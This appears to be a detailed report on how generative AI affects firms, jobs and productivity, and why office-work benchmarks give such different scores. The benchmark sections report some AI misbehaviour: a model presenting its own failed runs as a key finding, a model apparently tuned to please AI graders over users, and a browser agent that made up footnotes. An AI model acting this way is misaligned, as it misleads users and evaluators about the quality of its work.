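Ordinary companies report much smaller effects. The Banque de France surveyed about 7,000 firms between February and April 2026, leaving out finance and most trade. Genre and Parpais (2026) report that 67% of those with at least 20 employees used generative AI. The share ranged from 64% among firms with 20 to 49 employees to 83% among those with 1,000 or more. Firms used it mainly in support functions.

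Only 31% of the firms that used AI, or about a fifth of all firms, had already seen productivity gains. Some of the others may have barely started, since the survey counted experimental as well as intensive use. Genre and Parpais report that firms expect larger gains over the next three years, along with a moderate reduction in employment. The firms' answers are opinions, which can be as wrong as those of the developers in METR's trial. The small share claiming gains is notable because managers who have spent money on AI have some reason to overstate its benefits.

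In a survey covering twelve euro-area countries, French firms reported markedly less AI use than their peers. Mouabbi and Stumpner (2026), in *An AI Adoption Gap Among French Firms*, found that neither firm size nor industry explained the gap. French firms were less likely than others to cite a lack of skills as an obstacle, and more likely to cite data, privacy and ethics.

### Why use and quality come apart

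A worker's use of AI on a task is weak evidence that the AI does it well. People put up with poor drafts when the stakes are low, or when even a poor one saves them from starting with a blank page. Sometimes they don't notice the errors, as with many of the consultants who had access to GPT-4 for a case it got wrong. A firm may also pay for a tool because its competitors have one.

Inferring that models must be bad at whatever firms don't use them for is just as unreliable. In March 2026, Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory compared what language models could do in theory with how people used them at work. The Decoder reports that models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks in computing and mathematics, but actual use affected only 33%. Fortune (2026) reports that use was also far below the theoretical level in most other fields, although models could cover most tasks in areas such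 as law, finance and management.

Part of that gap comes from how the numbers were produced. The economists measured use from Claude's records alone, so they didn't count programmers' work with ChatGPT. The 94% is also an estimate of exposure, not a test result. But companies face obstacles that would leave a gap even if both numbers were accurate. City AM's *Anthropic* lists legal constraints, difficulty connecting AI to existing systems and the need for human oversight, and says the gap may last for years.

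Employers may not use a model for reasons that have little to do with the quality of its drafts. A law firm might have a model that writes excellent contracts and still not use it, because the firm can't share client files outside its offices or because a partner remains liable for every clause. Connecting an agent to a company's records takes work upfront, which may not be worthwhile for a job that comes up twice a year. Checking the output also takes time, which can cancel out the time saved, as it did with GPT-4o in GDPval.

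If long-standing Claude users get better results because they have learned how to use it, a newcomer may try a good model, get a poor answer and conclude that it can't do the job.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

If AI were replacing office workers on a large scale, payroll records should eventually show it. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, an American payroll company, to follow a fixed group of firms with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees from January 2021 to June 2026. It divides occupations into five groups by Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores.

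They found no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment rose by about 6% across the sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

For workers aged 22 to 25, though, employment has fallen by about 11% since 2022 in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grown by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. A year earlier, the shortfall was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

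Firms mostly reduced young people's employment by hiring fewer of them rather than by letting more go, and base pay did not diverge in the same way. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people tend to use Claude for automation, and was flat or rising where they mostly use it to assist their own work. This comparison relies on the Anthropic Economic Index, whose matching of conversations to jobs is uncertain.

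Brynjolfsson and his co-authors suggest that AI may be better at codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures, than at knowledge gained through years of practice. New graduates have mostly codified knowledge. This fits the tests, in which models do best when they are given everything they need in writing. But a firm can also stop hiring juniors because it expects AI to do their work soon, so falling recruitment isn't proof that models already do that work well.

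Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google instead blamed the gap on higher interest rates, while others pointed to overhiring by technology firms. These explanations have weakened, since the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. It also persists when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms and computing jobs, and when they account for remote work.

Three other problems are harder to dismiss. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for how much education each occupation requires, although AI's effect could work partly through education. Exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged somewhat before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, trace that difference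 mainly to the education, health care and public administration sectors. They also say that estimates adjusted for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method, and they don't claim that AI caused the decline.

### Unemployment and evidence from other countries

Young Americans' difficulties in exposed occupations haven't produced a jump in graduate unemployment. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined government survey data for June, July and August 2026, when many new graduates were looking for work. Unemployment among them was not notably higher than in previous summers. It also didn't rise significantly compared with older graduates or with young people without a degree. The result was the same when the researchers included people who wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed.

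Both American findings could be right. A graduate who can't find work as a junior programmer and takes a hospital job instead lowers employment in exposed occupations without adding to unemployment. National surveys also include far fewer young workers than ADP's records do, so they could miss a modest change. The overall unemployment rate was 4.2% in June 2026, according to Fortune (2026), and Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, concluded that AI had not yet had a significant effect on the American labour market.

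The evidence from Canada is similarly mixed. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Statistics Canada, 2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's potential exposure to AI. But the Bank of Canada found that the risk of unemployment had risen in highly exposed occupations compared with others. As in the ADP data, this was mainly because unemployed people had more trouble finding a job. Workers lost or left their jobs at similar rates in both groups. The Bank measured the rise from 2019, however, so AI can't have caused all of it.

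Royer and Tapp (2026), in *The Weakest Link*, report that Canada's youth labour market has weakened most for teenagers, with unemployment above 20% among 15- to 19-year-olds by mid-2026. Few teenagers have office jobs that a language model could do, so much of the weakness probably has other causes. Anyone who compares young and old workers without accounting for occupation could easily mistake this weakness for an effect of AI.

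Companies' announcements aren't a reliable guide to AI's effect on jobs. The French Treasury (DG Trésor) observes that the first redundancies attributed to AI were mainly in finance and IT, which are among the most exposed industries, but adds that firms sometimes blame AI for cuts they are making for other reasons. It also sees a slowdown in the employment of young workers, and considers it too early to determine AI's total effect on jobs.

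In the euro area, manufacturing and service firms that use AI more intensively tend to expect faster employment growth, according to the Banque de France (2026). The survey found no clear relationship in construction and trade. Growing firms may be more willing to invest in AI, so this doesn't show that AI creates jobs, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that firms adopt AI mainly to cut staff.

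### From faster tasks to productivity

Claude estimated that the average task in a chat would take a person 3.1 hours alone and about 15 minutes with its help, which is 12 times as fast. Anthropic expects a much smaller gain across the whole economy. It first estimated that widespread use of AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth over a decade. It lowered this to between 1.0 and 1.2 points after accounting for the tasks at which Claude fails, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*. Allowing for essential tasks that AI can't speed up reduces the estimate to between 0.6 and 0.8 points.

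Over ten years, an extra 1.8 percentage points of productivity growth a year would make workers about 20% more productive than they would otherwise be, while an extra 0.6 to 0.8 points would make them 6% to 8% more productive. These figures are projections from how people used Claude in November 2025, not measurements of output, and they rely on Claude's guesses about task times and success. The projections would be higher with better models.

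A single worker's week shows why the gains shrink so much. Suppose a task takes 4 hours of a 40-hour week, and Claude cuts it to 20 minutes. If every attempt succeeds, the worker saves 3 hours 40 minutes, or 9% of the week. If a third of attempts fail and the worker has to do the task by hand, the average saving falls to about 2 hours 20 minutes, or 6%. The worker produces more only if they can start something else in the time saved. For example, a consultant who finishes a report by Tuesday may have to wait until Friday for the client to read it.

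## Why the tests give such different answers

Models' progress over time can't explain why some tests give scores near 100% and others scores near zero. Six of the main results, in order of score:

| Test | Score | Date | Model | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountants' study | 100% | October 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Marking criteria met on four tasks |
| GDPval | 84.9% | April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Comparisons in which the model won or tied with a professional |
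| MIT survey | about 70% | Third quarter of 2025 | Several frontier models | Answers to 90-minute tasks that workers found usable without edits |
| Remote Labor Index | 15.8% | July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Projects a client would accept |
| GDPx | 12% | November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Average over 11 fields, some marked pass-or-fail |
| AA-Briefcase | 3% | June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Tasks on which the model met every criterion |

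The newest model in the table, Claude Opus 5.5, has the second-lowest score, but it fully completed 43.4% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam. Some of these figures are also out of date. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra at 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 16.4% less than four weeks after the test came out.

### What the model has to find and make

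Brand and Burnham compared three tests in February 2026, when the best scores were 74% on GDPval, 30% on APEX-Agents and 4% on the Remote Labor Index.

The tests differ in how much irrelevant material they give the model. GDPval supplies only the facts and files a task needs, while APEX-Agents mixes them with duplicates, half-finished projects and other clients' papers. In one APEX-Agents task, the agent must decide whether a data breach exposed personal data under European privacy law, using a file system that also contains privacy laws from elsewhere. This difference may help explain why scores were lower on APEX-Agents than on GDPval. It can't explain the 4% on the Remote Labor Index, which also supplies only what is necessary.

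A tidy brief is also more realistic for some kinds of work than others. Freelancers often start with a short brief and a few files from a stranger. But office workers move between many applications and have to keep their company's policies and strategy in mind, and none of the three tests covers this.

The kind of output probably explains more of the low score on the Remote Labor Index. Most of its projects produce something people can judge by looking or listening, whereas about 90% of APEX-Agents tasks produce a text reply and most GDPval tasks produce ordinary office files. For one project, a freelancer spent 60 hours making a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features. Brand and Burnham suspect such projects take so long because they involve many fiddly details. They add that two hours of an experienced corporate lawyer's time could cost more than the average freelance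 project, so a longer task isn't necessarily more valuable.

Models have particular trouble with work that requires looking at a screen. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports that METR's time horizons for such work are 40 to 100 times shorter than its headline figures. At that ratio, a model with a five-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of only three to seven and a half minutes in visual computer use. A strong general model can therefore do badly on the Remote Labor Index. The Decoder notes that Gemini 3 Pro passed only 1.25% of projects, fewer than much older systems, though the difference is only a few projects.

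Results also vary by type of work within a single company. OpenAI estimates that between August and October 2026 its agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analytical tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

### How people and models mark the work

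The same work can score 65% or zero, depending on the marking rule. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. The test covered 11 tasks and six models (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. But Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

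The criteria that models miss may be the ones that matter most. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models, it limited their output length so tightly that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. That conclusion would be unsafe to publish, however much credit the rest of the experiment earned.

IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI promoted GPT-6.2 Astra in November with results from tests that used different marking rules. Agents' Last Exam gave partial credit. On a test of legal work, a submission with even one material error, such as an invented citation, scored zero on the main measure. On AA-AnalystAgent, a test of finding figures in spreadsheets and reports, Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts.

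That last figure is consistent with very different accuracy on a single attempt. If Astra always got the same questions right and always failed the others, its single-attempt accuracy would also be 62.5%. If it had the same chance of getting each question right, its accuracy would be 91%, because 0.91⁵ is about 0.625.

Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose when models replaced human judges, but scores for answers from the MIT survey fell sharply when Claude Opus 4.7 replaced them. Brand and Burnham think a model judge is reasonable for APEX-Agents, whose criteria are self-contained facts. The choice of judge should matter least for work graded on such facts and most for designs or advice.

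### Tools that hold a model back

Brand and Burnham think weak scaffolds may have lowered scores on both the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents. In one of the index's original scaffolds, agents worked on a Linux desktop, which can't run Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360, so they had to use less capable substitutes. The other scaffold strongly encouraged agents to use a fixed set of media tools. For example, agents made videos with Google's Veo 3 Preview, which had trouble displaying text.

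At first, agents also had only an hour and little relevant software. The researchers installed more programs and allowed much more time before testing Claude Opus 4.5, but it still passed only about 4% of projects. Lack of time and software therefore can't have been the main reason for the low scores, at least for models of that generation.

APEX-Agents has a different problem. The agent has to learn how to use the 79 tools in its scaffold, even though many of them just repackage Python software that it could use directly. Brand and Burnham suspect that models would do better in a coding scaffold such as Claude Code, but they didn't test this.

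Tests can also contain mistakes. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch's latest reviews graded one of eight benchmarks "Verified" and three "Flawed", and that too little information had been published to judge the other four. According to Under30CEO, SemiAnalysis, which publishes GDPx, found that nearly half the tasks in a popular coding benchmark were broken. A task that nobody can complete as written lowers every model's score.

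### Tasks chosen because models fail them

Developers of a new test usually want it to be hard, because a test that models already pass can't show which model is better. The experts who wrote the APEX-Agents tasks used language models to help make the tasks harder. Kan and colleagues call difficulty the most notable thing about GDPx, since a top score of 12% leaves plenty of room to tell future models apart.

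This is a sensible way to rank models but a poor way to measure how much work they can do. Suppose an analyst does 1,000 different tasks and a model can do 900 of them. The model would score 12% on a test made from the 100 tasks it can't do and 14 that it can, even though it can do 90% of the analyst's tasks. The MIT survey left out tasks that needed anything beyond text, so its 70% is probably too high for office work as a whole.

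Removing tasks that models have mastered has the same effect. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its evaluation because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. If the task had stayed in, Epoch would have reported one success instead of none.

Barton argues that this process is pushing benchmarks beyond what any one person can do. As models improve, some tasks take many experts tens of hours to build, and a single professional couldn't complete them without similar time and help. He thinks this makes sense because work that only AI can fully do is likely to be among the most valuable, just as cars are useful because they go faster than people can run.

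His accounting experiment supports part of the argument. The licensed accountants' scores ranged from 0% to about 90%, so none of their attempts met every criterion. They would have scored zero under the all-or-nothing rule under which Claude Fable 5 scored 3% on AA-Briefcase. A low score on a strict test therefore doesn't show that a model is worse than a person. To find out whether 12% on GDPx is below human level, somebody would have to give professionals the same files and the same eight hours.

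But the argument doesn't apply to the Remote Labor Index, because professionals had already completed all of its projects. A result of 15.8% there does mean that the model usually fell short of a person. Barton's employer, Mercor, also has a commercial interest in ever harder benchmarks.

### One quarterly report, marked in different ways

An example shows how much these conditions can matter. Suppose a wealth manager needs a quarterly report for each client. Each report must meet ten requirements, including the correct return on each fund, the right fees and a readable chart. A model and the colleague who usually writes the reports both meet each requirement 95% of the time. The brief contains all the facts, and a careful person checks the result.

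If only a perfect report counts, the model scores 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. Each row below changes one condition and leaves the others alone.

| Change | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Partial credit for each requirement | 95% |
| Win-or-tie rate against the equally good colleague | 73% |
| Facts scattered over five or more files | 40% |
| The chart becomes an animation, which the model gets right half the time | 32% |
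| A poor scaffold cuts success on each requirement to 93% | 48% |
| The judge wrongly rejects 8% of the requirements that the model met | 26% |
| The judge misses half of the model's errors | 78% |
| Only clients whose reports the model got wrong last quarter | 0–60% |

Most of the example's inputs are invented, but two come from real tests. The effect of scattered facts is based on the drop from about 55% to 40% of criteria met that Artificial Analysis found on AA-Briefcase. The 8% error rate is what Mercor measured for its judge on APEX-Agents.

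In the last row, the score depends on why the model failed. If it fails on the same clients every quarter, perhaps because their accounts are unusually complicated, it scores zero. If last quarter's errors were bad luck, it scores 60% again. So choosing tasks that a model has failed lowers its score only to the extent that it fails the same tasks repeatedly.

With scattered facts, an animation and the overly strict judge combined, the score falls to 9% for the same model that scores 95% with partial credit. Real errors tend to occur together, which would make the drops smaller, but each change would usually still move the score in the same direction.

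### Training aimed at the tests

Developers can also raise scores by training models for the tests, as OpenAI did with an experimental model on GDPval. Hong and colleagues compare this to coaching a high school student for the SAT, an American college entrance exam.

A higher score of this kind can reflect a real improvement. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI trained GPT-6.2 Astra to follow the templates that professionals supply for slides, spreadsheets and documents. That should help customers as well as impress graders on a test like GDPval. The score becomes misleading when people take it as evidence about work the developer didn't train the model to do.

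Memorising answers is a simpler problem, and test-makers can reduce it by keeping questions secret. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* reports that Artificial Analysis raised the share of hidden tests in its overall index from 20% to 45%. Over two updates in one week, Claude Fable 5.1's score fell from 66 to 53 and GPT-6 Astra's from 61 to 53, which erased Fable's five-point lead even though neither model had changed. Artificial Analysis also changed the mix of tests at the same time, so the drops don't show how much the models had memorised.

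Models may also learn what graders like. The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, considers GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which might not be what the user wants. Kan and colleagues also found OpenAI's newest models extremely unpleasant to work with and blamed heavy use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its results. These are impressions and guesses about the cause, but an automated test could easily miss the kind of failure they describe.

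The GDPx results are evidence that recent gains don't come only from training for particular tests. GPT-6 Astra scored 9.6% when the benchmark launched at the start of November, and GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November, scored about twice as much. OpenAI had little time to train a model for the test, but it could have trained on similar tasks, so the scores could still be somewhat inflated. Nobody has a good estimate of how much such training inflates scores across office work.

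### Why parity on a test hasn't transformed the economy

Even the best general benchmark scores don't guarantee acceptable work for a particular employer. In November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led Epoch's index combining many benchmarks. This evidence comes from only one organisation.

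Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch, had tried to automate three of his own tasks in February:

- **Rebuilding an interactive website for an economic model.** Claude Code produced a working site, but many of its predictions were far from the original's.
- **Writing a newsletter article.** Claude Opus 4.5 made so many small errors that Ho would rather have started again, even after he had given it about forty comments over two rounds.
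- **Publishing an article on two websites.** This usually takes Ho about two hours. ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, copied the main text to one site but made up the footnotes.

In the essay about these attempts, Ho argues that GDPval has been a poor leading indicator of automation. Models had matched experts on the test, but AI's economic effects remained small. He thinks this is because benchmarks have to be quick and easy to run, which favours tidy tasks with clear endings over the messier work of real jobs.

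The tests may accurately measure what models can do, even if companies have not yet had time to make use of it. Ho was writing only about two months after GPT-5.2 reached parity on GDPval, and few companies could have reorganised their work so quickly. In October, Barton still saw little or no contribution from AI to American productivity growth, but he expected substantial gains in accounting even if models stopped improving.

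Epoch's experience suggests that delay is only part of the explanation. Its staff were keen to use AI and could try it immediately, but most of the AI's work wasn't good enough. When a model became good enough at basic charts, Epoch partly automated that step. Hong and colleagues conclude that economic effects will grow as models reach an acceptable standard on more tasks. If so, work might change little as models go from meeting 40% of the criteria to 65%, but a great deal as they go from 65% to 100%.

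The threshold is probably less sharp than that, since a flawed draft still saves time if fixing it is quicker than starting from scratch. Brand and Burnham expect AI that scores high on benchmarks to change jobs much as coding agents have changed programming, with people spending less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it.

Even if AI fully succeeds at one task, the bottleneck may just move to another. Epoch's staff prepare for podcast interviews mainly by writing questions in advance. If Claude wrote better questions than they do, Ho expects the hard part would become understanding those questions and asking good follow-ups during the recording.

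## Extending the measured trends forward

Tests give widely different estimates of how good models are, but almost all of them show models improving, and several researchers have extended the trends to 2030. Anyone who does this assumes that whatever produced the past gains will keep producing them at a similar rate. They also have to assume a shape for the curve, which matters more the further ahead they project.

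Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR estimates each model's time horizon without using the model's release date. The growth appears only when METR plots the horizons against time. The exponential rise is therefore a real pattern in the results, not a product of the formula used to estimate the horizons, but nothing in the formula implies that the rise will continue.

### The MIT projection for 2030

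Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030, frontier models will complete 88–97% of the text tasks in their survey well enough to use without edits. They project that the models' work will be as good as an average worker's on 85–96% of the tasks and better on 78–91%.

For example, if models succeeded on a task 60% of the time in mid-2024, they had 1.5 successes for every failure. The survey's rise from 60% to 70% in 15 months matches an increase of 0.36 a year in the log-odds of success, which multiplies that ratio by e^0.36, or 1.43, each year. At that rate, models would have about 11 successes for every failure after five and a half years.

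| Date | Log-odds of success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | 0.41 | 60% |
| Mid-2025 | 0.77 | 68% |
| Mid-2026 | 1.13 | 75% |
| Mid-2027 | 1.49 | 82% |
| Mid-2028 | 1.85 | 86% |
| Mid-2029 | 2.21 | 90% |
| Start of 2030 | 2.39 | 92% |

The survey's equation for frontier models has a slightly higher yearly gain, 0.41, which gives 93%. Most of the spread in the published range comes from task length. In mid-2024, the fitted success rate was 67% for tasks of about six minutes and 44% for tasks of about five days. A yearly gain of 0.41 would raise those rates to 95% and 88% at the start of 2030.

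Mertens and colleagues call these figures an upper bound because they assume the recent pace will last but see good reasons for it to slow, including the cost of ever more computing power. The bound is a judgment about what is likely, so models could still exceed the projected rates if progress sped up. The survey's trend would miss any acceleration after August 2025, the date of its newest model.

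The projection also depends on the top of the curve, which the survey barely observed. Fitted success rates in 2024 ran from 44% to 67% for nearly all tasks, so the path from there to 97% comes from the formula. The team got similar results with one alternative formula, but others could differ near the top. The raters may also limit how high scores can go. If workers reject 5% of perfectly good answers, even a flawless model will never score above 95%.

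### What the last few points are worth

Under the same equation, the last few percentage points take the longest to gain. At 0.36 a year, a model needs about six years to go from 50% to 90%, and nearly seven more to reach 99%. Mertens and colleagues say near-perfect work at an average worker's standard might arrive by 2035, though they consider that estimate much less certain.

If someone is responsible for 100 outputs, and each takes ten minutes to check and an hour to redo, the work takes 100 hours without AI.

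| | 90% usable | 99% usable |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs | 10 | 1 |
| Time to check all 100 | 16 h 40 min | 16 h 40 min |
| Time to redo the faulty ones | 10 h | 1 h |
| Total | 26 h 40 min | 17 h 40 min |
| Checking time per fault found | 1 h 40 min | 16 h 40 min |

Cutting errors by nine-tenths saves only a third of the total time, because the checker doesn't know which output is faulty and still has to read all of them. The larger saving comes from not checking at all. When 90% of outputs are correct, checking is worthwhile if a missed error would do more damage than losing 1 hour 40 minutes of the checker's time. At 99%, that threshold rises to more than two full working days. Most people would then stop checking meeting notes but keep checking tax returns.

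Even at 99% reliability, the chance that all 100 outputs are right is only 37%, if errors are independent. Establishing that a model is this reliable also takes a long record. An unbroken run of 29 good outputs is enough to be 95% confident that the true rate is above 90%, but for 99% it takes about 300. A firm that does a task twice a month would need more than twelve years to collect that many, and by then it would have changed models many times.

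### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single test can't track progress for long, because models eventually score near its ceiling. Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, to put models from different years on one scale by combining many benchmarks. It fits a logistic curve for each benchmark, which in simplified form is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s* × (*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *s* sets how sharply scores rise as capability increases. Epoch estimates all three together from published scores and its own tests. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through other models that were tested on both sets of benchmarks.

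On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and an *s* of 0.2, a model rated 140 would score 12%, one rated 150 would score 50%, and one rated 160 would score 88%. Between 170 and 180, the score would rise only from 98% to nearly 100%. The benchmark barely distinguishes between models at that level, so the index has to rely on harder benchmarks.

Epoch AI arbitrarily set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. The scale has no maximum. According to Epoch, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best models without this feature had been gaining about 6 points a year.

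Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on 9 November 2026, five points above the previous best, GPT-6 Astra. Epoch's trend line, which uses data from the start of September, gives 168 for that week, with a 90% prediction range of 164.5 to 174.1. The record was near the top of that range and about five months ahead of the trend. In Epoch's newsletter, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart call it notable but caution that it is only one data point.

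Revisions to the index make Fable 5.2's lead over the trend harder to judge. Lee reported a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, but Epoch later gave it as 169, a change half the size of that lead. Scores can shift as results come in from other models and tests. Epoch also changed its statistical method in the autumn, which moved the scores of stronger models by about a point on average.

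Models with the same overall score can also have different strengths. In Lee's comparison, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by two points overall but trailed it by three on software engineering. The index shares the weaknesses of its benchmarks too, including developers' efforts to train models for them.

If the trend continues, the index will reach about 212 at the start of 2030, but it includes no method for converting that score into a share of office tasks.

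### Exponential or S-shaped growth

The index and METR's time horizons may reflect the same progress, even though the index rises linearly and the time horizons rise exponentially. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double every 4.3 months, which is almost exactly METR's figure.

People can therefore draw very different conclusions from the same trend, depending on the units they use. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) extends a trend in which the difficulty of tasks that models can do doubles every seven months. It concludes that AI systems are becoming over three times as capable each year and will be over 1,000 times as capable within six years.

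If difficulty means task length, as on METR's chart, a thousandfold increase means a more modest improvement. Suppose a model completes half of all one-hour tasks, and its successor completes half of all tasks 1,000 times as long. The successor would complete 96% of one-hour tasks under METR's relationship between length and success, or 72% under the MIT survey's much flatter one. Either would be a large gain, but it would not make the successor 1,000 times as useful for one-hour tasks.

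A more basic dispute is whether the growth is exponential at all. Many technologies follow an S-curve, growing exponentially at first and then levelling off. The early parts of the two curves look almost the same. In this invented example, both start at a one-hour horizon and initially double about every six months, but the S-curve has a ceiling of 100 hours:

| Years from start | Exponential | S-curve |
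|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 1 | 4 hours | 3.9 hours |
| 2 | 16 hours | 13.9 hours |
| 3 | 64 hours | 39 hours |
| 4 | 256 hours | 72 hours |
| 5 | 1,024 hours | 91 hours |

Two years of data weren't enough to tell which curve was right. Three years might not be enough either, because METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, much wider than the gap between 39 and 64 hours.

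Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's results for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025, in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* The curve's inflection point, where growth begins to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. METR had put any such point far in the future. The mean squared error was 27 for the S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential. If the unit is minutes, as the size of the numbers suggests, the S-curve typically missed by about 5 minutes and the exponential by about 18.

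This comparison favours the S-curve. Ge and colleagues chose their curve to minimise errors in minutes, while METR fitted the logarithms of the horizons, which gives a 10% miss on a five-minute horizon the same weight as a 10% miss on a three-hour one. Measured in minutes, the second miss is 36 times as large, so the newest models dominate the score. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that they tested the curves only on the data used to fit them. They say they aim to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, not to make a rigorous forecast. The version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

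Later results exceed the ceiling implied by the simple S-curve. Such a curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point with an estimated horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the ceiling can't have been much above four and a half hours. METR later estimated horizons of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR had revised its test in between, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same percentage gives about seven hours, still below the 8.5-hour low end of the interval for Mythos Preview.

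Ge and colleagues also proposed a model that is harder to dismiss. It treats the time horizon as the product of two S-curves, one for basic ability and one for reasoning. In this model, growth in basic ability began to slow in November 2024, as reasoning was starting to improve quickly, and growth in reasoning would begin to slow in June 2026. The researchers prove that a product of S-curves can keep growing rapidly as long as each new curve takes over from the last. Progress levels off after the final one. They think the main disagreement is over whether another advance as large as reasoning will come, which can't be determined from the data.

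Forecasts from this model stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flatten. METR's original series ended in May, too early to test this forecast, when the test was running out of long tasks. Other evidence shows no plateau so far. Epoch's index reached its record in November, results on METR's new tasks that month showed some abilities still improving exponentially, and success rates on OpenAI's internal research tasks rose quickly until October. But a few months of results on different measures can't rule out a slowdown that is only beginning.

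Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a better method, comparing eight curves by how well they predicted later results. The researchers fitted each curve to the models released up to a given date, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added another result and repeated the process. On METR's horizons, Epoch's index and a set of mathematics tests, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for earlier models and one for reasoning models, with the second rising two to three times as fast. For METR's data, a straight line means exponential growth, because the researchers fitted the curves to the logarithm of the horizon.

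None of the eight curves levels off, so the exercise didn't test the S-curve directly. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* included a curve that does, and it fitted as well as three others. The forecasts varied widely even without a plateau. With steady growth, models would reach a horizon of 125 years of human work between mid-2031 and late 2033. With accelerating growth, they could reach it as early as mid-2028.

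Office work may not follow any of these curves. Epoch found the acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can train models on huge numbers of checked attempts. A legal memo or a marketing plan is hard to check automatically, so progress on such work could be slower. A fourth measure, which allows models only five attempts at unusual machine-learning problems and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

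### How earlier projections turned out

Extending several of the trends forward gave forecasts that were too low. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour, and METR's long-run trend was a doubling every seven months. That implied a horizon of nearly four hours by April 2026, when Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours.

Progress on Epoch's index accelerated by 90% in April 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a line based on earlier results would also have fallen short. Even the trend for models without reasoning, which runs to February 2025, reaches only about 146 when extended to November 2026, 28 points below the record. But both misses have much to do with the arrival of reasoning models, so they are closer to one surprise than two and don't show that projections are usually too low.

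GDPval scores also rose faster than expected. In 2025, Patwardhan and colleagues described them as rising roughly linearly. A straight line from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the first results, gives a win-or-tie rate of 58% for December 2025 and 68% for April 2026, but the best published scores were 74.1% and 84.9%. Some of the difference came from better tools, more reasoning effort and extra ties, so the models themselves may have been closer to the line.

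The straight line also has to fail eventually, because it would pass 100% in mid-2027. Nobody can track the original series until then, because OpenAI has switched to GDPval v2, an internal test with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on v2 than GPT-6 Astra, but that gain can't extend the original series because it comes from a different test.

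The MIT projection hasn't had a comparable check. Its first version, from April 2026, reported a rise from about 50% to 65% on tasks of three to four hours. Extending that rise in log-odds gives 94% at the start of 2030, compared with 93% from the July equation, which has a higher starting point but a slower rise. The projection therefore barely changed when the number of ratings more than tripled. But both versions describe the same period, so comparing them can't show whether the trend continued.

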